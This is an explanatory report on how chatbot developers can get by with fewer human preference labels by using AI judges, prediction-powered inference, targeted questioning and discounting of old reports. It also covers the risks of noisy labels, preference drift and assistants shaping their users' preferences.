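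*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found almost no benefit from choosing which pairs of replies to label, rather than picking them at random, when training chatbots of up to 7 billion parameters. Choosing the pairs took about 20 times as long and didn't significantly improve how often a judge preferred the trained chatbot's replies. In one fragile model, though, it prevented occasional collapses in general ability. AI models supplied all the labels.

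The two studies used nearly opposite rules. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos chose evenly matched pairs, while Oh and colleagues looked for requests the chatbot was unsure how to answer, then took the pairs of replies with the largest predicted gap. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) argue that many existing rules don't suit preference data, and report that their own rules need fewer labels on real datasets. Developers can't assume a rule will save labels until they have tested it against random choice.

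### Sending people only the uncertain cases

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested a way to divide work between people and an AI rater. The rater searched the web to check 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. It judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of valid verdicts that matched the majority. The researchers used people's verdicts for the 280 sentences where the rater's confidence was 62% or lower.

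| Who judged | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences | Accuracy on the 280 uncertain ones |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| People alone, by majority vote | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| AI, with people judging the 280 | 89.3% | 71.3% |
| The same, with people seeing the AI's evidence | 91.3% | 84.5% |

Raters were most accurate when they saw the AI's search results and quotations but not its reasoning or verdict. When they saw the reasoning and verdict too, they tended to repeat the AI's mistakes. Once the raters had more practice, the search results and quotations no longer helped them, and seeing everything, including the AI's confidence, made them less accurate.

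The AI rater made about 236 mistakes, and about 125 of them were on sentences it was confident about, so more than half of its mistakes never reached a person. A developer who uses this method also needs to send people a random sample of the confident cases.

The method may work less well for preferences. Checking facts is a skill, and the AI's confidence was a fairly good guide to its accuracy at that task. But an AI judge can be confident even when people are divided. Banerjee and colleagues' labelling model was so consistent on helpfulness that a 62% threshold would presumably have sent very few cases to people. Before relying on a judge's confidence, a developer would have to compare it with how often people agree with the judge.

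### Choosing whom to ask

An AI model predicts some people's preferences better than others', so the same number of questions can help some people more than others. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, propose choosing questions by who would benefit. A small model predicts each person's choices from a profile, and three larger models make their own predictions. The method uses the differences to estimate how wrong the small model is. The value of asking a person one more question is then roughly proportional to:

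expected error × priority × (label quality + 0.5)^(ρ − 1)

Priority is a weight the developer chooses, for example to favour the people a product is meant for. Label quality measures how well the training labels match each person's preferences, with 1 as a perfect score. Lowering ρ (rho) directs more questions to people the labels represent poorly. Quality makes no difference when ρ is 1, but when ρ is −5, someone with a quality of 0.77 gets 26% more weight than someone with a quality of 0.82.

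Ding and colleagues used true labels for 20% of comparisons and the small model's predictions for the rest. The resulting models achieved 75% to 86% of the improvement that true labels for every comparison would have produced, compared with 50% to 59% for the best competing method. But even that full improvement was small, apparently about one or two points on a 100-point scale.

Favouring one group can make the labels worse for everyone else. When Ding and colleagues doubled the priority of a random tenth of people and left ρ at 1, that tenth received over a third of the questions. Label quality rose by 9 to 10 points for the favoured group, but fell for the average person and for the people the labels represented worst. Setting ρ to −5 reduced both those losses and the favoured group's gain.

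The "people" in this experiment were invented characters with synthetic preferences, so the method still needs to be tested with human answers. It could also miss someone whom all four models misjudge in the same way. If the models share a stereotype, their predictions will agree, which makes it unlikely that the person will be asked.

### Correcting many predictions with a few answers

Prediction-powered inference combines a large number of AI predictions with a small number of human answers. Suppose a developer wants to know what share of users would prefer a new version of a chatbot. An AI judge picks the new version in 62% of 100,000 comparisons. People and the judge then both assess another 1,000 comparisons, chosen at random. The judge picks the new version in 61% of these, and people pick it in 55%. The judge therefore overestimates the new version's share by about six points, and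 subtracting six from 62% gives a corrected estimate of 56%.

The correction removes the judge's average bias, whatever caused it. The remaining random error depends on r, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. If AI predictions are plentiful and the developer gives them the right weight, each human answer is as informative as 1/(1 − r²) answers would be without the predictions.

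| Correlation with human answers (r) | What each answer is worth | Answers needed to match 1,000 without AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.04 | 960 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 750 |
| 0.7 | 1.96 | 510 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 190 |

At the digital twins' average correlation of 0.20, the developer would need 4% fewer human answers. Even a correlation of 0.7 would only halve the number needed, and adding more predictions can't reduce it further.

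The method also corrects only an average. The developer would learn how many people want blunter replies, but not which people.

### Why the saving is often less than half

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge no better than the model it evaluates can at most halve the number of human labels needed. The limit applies if the judge gives the correct pass-or-fail verdict at least half the time, but no more often than the model succeeds. In that case r², the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the correct ones, can't exceed 0.5, and no unbiased method that samples cases at random can reduce the number of labels by more than half.

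Suppose that 90 of a model's 100 replies are good. A judge that passes every reply agrees with the correct verdict 90% of the time, but it saves no human labels because it never identifies a bad reply. A judge that catches all ten bad replies but wrongly rejects ten good ones also has 90% agreement. Its r² is 0.44, however, so each human label is worth 1.8 labels used without the judge, the most that any judge with 90% agreement could achieve here.

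Dorner and colleagues tested AI judges on a multiple-choice exam and a chatbot benchmark, and found that even at best the judges would usually reduce the number of labels needed by less than half. With pass-or-fail verdicts, the only exceptions were leading models judging a much weaker one. The reduction can be larger if judging is easier than doing the task. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model it evaluates could in theory reduce the labels needed by three quarters.

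The theorem often won't apply when people compare two chatbots. If the chatbots are evenly matched, each wins half the time, and a useful judge agrees with people more often than that. But if the judge agrees with people 75% of the time and its errors favor each chatbot equally often, r is still only 0.5. An r of 0.9 requires 95% agreement. The two researchers who checked Banerjee and colleagues' judge agreed with each other on only 80% of helpfulness comparisons, so 95% may be impossible for any judge. Inconsistency in people's answers can therefore limit the saving even when the judge is excellent.

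Developers can reduce the number of human labels they need a little further by choosing carefully which items people label. In *Metric Match*, Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026) drew 20 random sets of items and kept the one on which AI judges agreed with each other about as much as they did overall. This reduced the number of human labels needed to assess a judge by 32.5%. The method depends on AI models disagreeing with each other in much the same way as they disagree with people.

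Another approach is to model the judge's mistakes. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen et al., 2026) used a small set of human labels to estimate how often a judge catches real failures and how often it raises false alarms. With 100 human labels and 10,000 AI labels, every practical method performed clearly worse than one given the judge's exact error rates. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar et al., 2026) restricted those rates to a plausible range. This allowed some bias but reduced the average squared error by up to about 30%, mostly when human labels were scarcest.

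### From 100,000 reports to 10,000

Suppose a developer used to collect 100,000 comparisons a year and can now collect only 10,000. It had been using 80,000 for training, 15,000 for monthly updates that track changing preferences, and 5,000 for the final evaluation of a new version.

If the developer cut the reports for every stage by 90%, the final evaluation would have only 500. Its margin of error would grow from 1.4 percentage points to 4.4, so a version that 53% of people preferred would look like a tie. Cutting the training reports most makes more sense, because AI feedback can replace many of them, while the developer can check whether the replacement worked only by asking people.

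| Use | Reports before | Reports after | What the developer gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 80,000 | 4,000 | Unusual preferences |
| Updating | 15,000 | 2,250 | Speed in noticing changes |
| Final evaluation | 5,000 | 3,750 | Detail about small groups |

With an AI judge whose correlation with people is 0.5, 3,750 human reports give the same overall precision as 5,000 without one. But the number of reports from a group that makes up 2% of users falls from 100 to 75. The margin of error for that group rises from 9.8 points to 11.3, unless the judge predicts its members' answers well enough to make up for the smaller sample.

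The developer used to measure a preference each month to within 2.8 points, using the updating reports. With 2,250 of these reports a year, the monthly margin of error is 7.2 points, and even a quarterly estimate has a margin of 4.1. The developer will notice large changes late and may miss small ones.

Training loses the most from having fewer human reports. If 1% of people share an unusual preference, the number of training reports from them falls from 800 to 40. AI can label the other 76,000 comparisons, but its labels will tend to follow the majority's preferences. Choosing carefully whom to ask would help, though Ding and colleagues used true labels for 20% of comparisons, and the share here is only 5%.

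### The same number of noisier reports

Suppose the developer still gets 100,000 reports, but people are more tired or careless. If they click the wrong reply at random 34% of the time, their reports contain roughly as much information as 10,000 good ones.

To evaluate new versions as precisely as before, the developer would need 50,000 of these reports. If 15,000 still went to updating, they would be only as informative as 1,500 good ones. The remaining 35,000 would go to training and be equivalent to about 3,500 good ones. The developer would sacrifice much the same things as in the first case, but would also have to pay for ten times as many reports.

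An AI judge would be less useful too, because it can't predict accidental clicks. A judge that has a correlation of 0.5 with error-free answers would have a correlation of only 0.16 with answers that include these clicks, and it would save less than 3% of reports instead of 25%.

A developer who didn't notice the errors would probably leave 5,000 reports in the final evaluation and quote the old margin of error of 1.4 points. A version that 53% of people preferred would then get about 51% of the recorded choices and look like a tie. Asking people the same question twice would expose the problem, because even those with a firm preference would give the same answer only about 55% of the time.

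### The same number of reports from people the AI has influenced

In the last case, 100,000 careful reports arrive, but 90,000 come from people whose preferences the assistant has already changed. Suppose that 40% of people who have never used the assistant want one to make decisions for them, compared with 60% of regular users, and that using it caused the whole difference. The developer will estimate that 58% of people want this, with a margin of error of only 0.3 points.

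A sensible developer would reserve the 10,000 reports from people who haven't used the assistant, with 5,000 for final evaluation and 5,000 for updating. These reports would help it distinguish changes caused by the assistant from changes in the wider world. The developer would train on the other 90,000, giving up training data that is independent of its own product. The comparison would still be rough, because people who avoid an assistant probably differ from its users in other ways.

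Prediction-powered inference wouldn't help, because it corrects AI predictions towards people's answers. If 58% of people say they want an assistant to decide for them, and a judge trained on users' reports predicts the same figure, there will be nothing to correct.

The three kinds of shrinkage look different in the measures that developers usually watch:

| Measure | Fewer reports | Noisier reports | Reports from people the AI has influenced |
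|---|---|---|---|
| Number collected | Falls by 90% | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Quoted margin of error, if the developer divides reports as before | Grows | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Consistency on repeated questions | Unchanged | Falls sharply | Unchanged or higher |
| Reward model's accuracy on new reports | Probably falls a little | Falls | Unchanged or higher |
| User ratings | May fall later | May fall later | May rise |

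A drop in the number of reports is obvious. Developers can detect severe noise by repeating questions, but they can miss a smaller increase, since swapping 10% of Wu's training labels hardly changed accuracy. A shift in preferences can leave every measure in the table looking normal or better. To detect it, the developer needs answers from people the assistant hasn't influenced, or from users before they started using it.

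### When old reports outnumber new ones

A developer that runs short of new reports may rely more on old ones. Suppose it has kept 500,000 reports from the past five years and now collects 10,000 a year. The new reports make up only 2% of the total. Even if the developer halves a report's weight with each year of age, the new ones get only about 9% of the total weight. The cut in supply makes the model slower to reflect changes in people's preferences.

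Giving old reports less weight helps. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes research in which reducing their weight exponentially limited the total loss from errors as preferences drifted, while standard direct preference optimization got worse. But a developer who discounts old reports heavily has even less data to train on.

Some preferences change quickly. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks. Each person described an experience they had planned, such as a new activity, and rated six preferences it might affect, then rated the same six again about two weeks later. After 17.5% of the 470 experiences that went ahead, between two and five of the ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Some of this change was probably ordinary inconsistency.

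*WASP* (2026) reports that language models predicted people's Amazon reviews and research abstracts best when given the most recent part of each writer's history.

Li and colleagues also tested whether AI models detect when a preference changes. They created 360 imaginary users, each with six months of conversations. In one example, a woman who likes philosophical discussion through questions and answers becomes a chief executive and starts to prefer direct advice. She mentions the new job but not the new preference. When she later asks whether it is better to be respected or liked, the model has to pick which of five replies she would now want.

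The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, was right 52.8% of the time overall. When a preference had changed, all 25 chose the outdated option more often than if their mistakes had been spread evenly among the wrong answers. The test is deliberately hard and includes only questions that five models got wrong without the conversation history. A new job also doesn't determine what someone wants from a chatbot, so even a good friend might guess wrong. Adding one sentence that stated the change raised the accuracy of two of the newest models by 11 to 22 points, so a short new report can be more useful than months of old conversation.

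### Holding people to their record

An assistant that acts on an old preference can also block new evidence. If it offers the chief executive two philosophical discussions, she will choose the better one. Her choice will seem to confirm that she likes philosophical discussion, although she would have preferred direct advice.

To avoid this, the assistant could occasionally offer something that doesn't fit her record. *PEARL* (2026) describes a simulation in which 75% of users reversed their preferences over three rounds. Every method did much worse at first, but one that kept trying other options eventually scored 3.6 points higher than one that always chose what currently looked best. However, people whose preferences haven't changed will sometimes get replies they like less. Asking them directly might annoy them less.

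Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) suggest in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that something similar could happen to a whole population. In their mathematical model, people tell an AI system what they believe, the system combines their views, and each person treats the result as independent evidence. But the result already includes that person's own view, so they count it twice. They then report more confident beliefs to the system, which passes the extra confidence on to everyone else.

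Let N be the number of people, a the weight the AI system gives each person's stated view, and b the weight each person gives the system's view. A weight of 1 means trusting the other's view as much as one's own. If N × a × b is greater than 1, the group almost certainly settles on a false belief. With 100 people, this happens if a and b are both above 0.1. If the product is less than 1, the group eventually finds the truth.

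The model concerns beliefs about a fact, so it doesn't apply directly to preferences, which may have no correct answer. It also assumes that people never take into account that the system has learned from them. But a similar loop could affect preferences if people take a chatbot's suggestions as a sign of what everyone else wants, adopt them, and then report them as their own.

Qiu and colleagues looked for signs of such a loop in about 740,000 conversations with OpenAI's models. After each of three model version changes, the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages fell below its earlier trend. The evidence was weaker when they followed the most active users individually, as all six measures pointed towards less variety but only two were statistically significant. Over the whole year, variety in these subjects rose among users of one family of models and fell among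 users of another.

The researchers call this early evidence, because something else may have changed at the same time as the models. They recommend that AI companies run randomised experiments, since companies can control which users get which version. A developer could also track variety in its own preference reports. A drop in variety wouldn't prove that the AI caused it, but would be a good reason to ask people who don't use the system.
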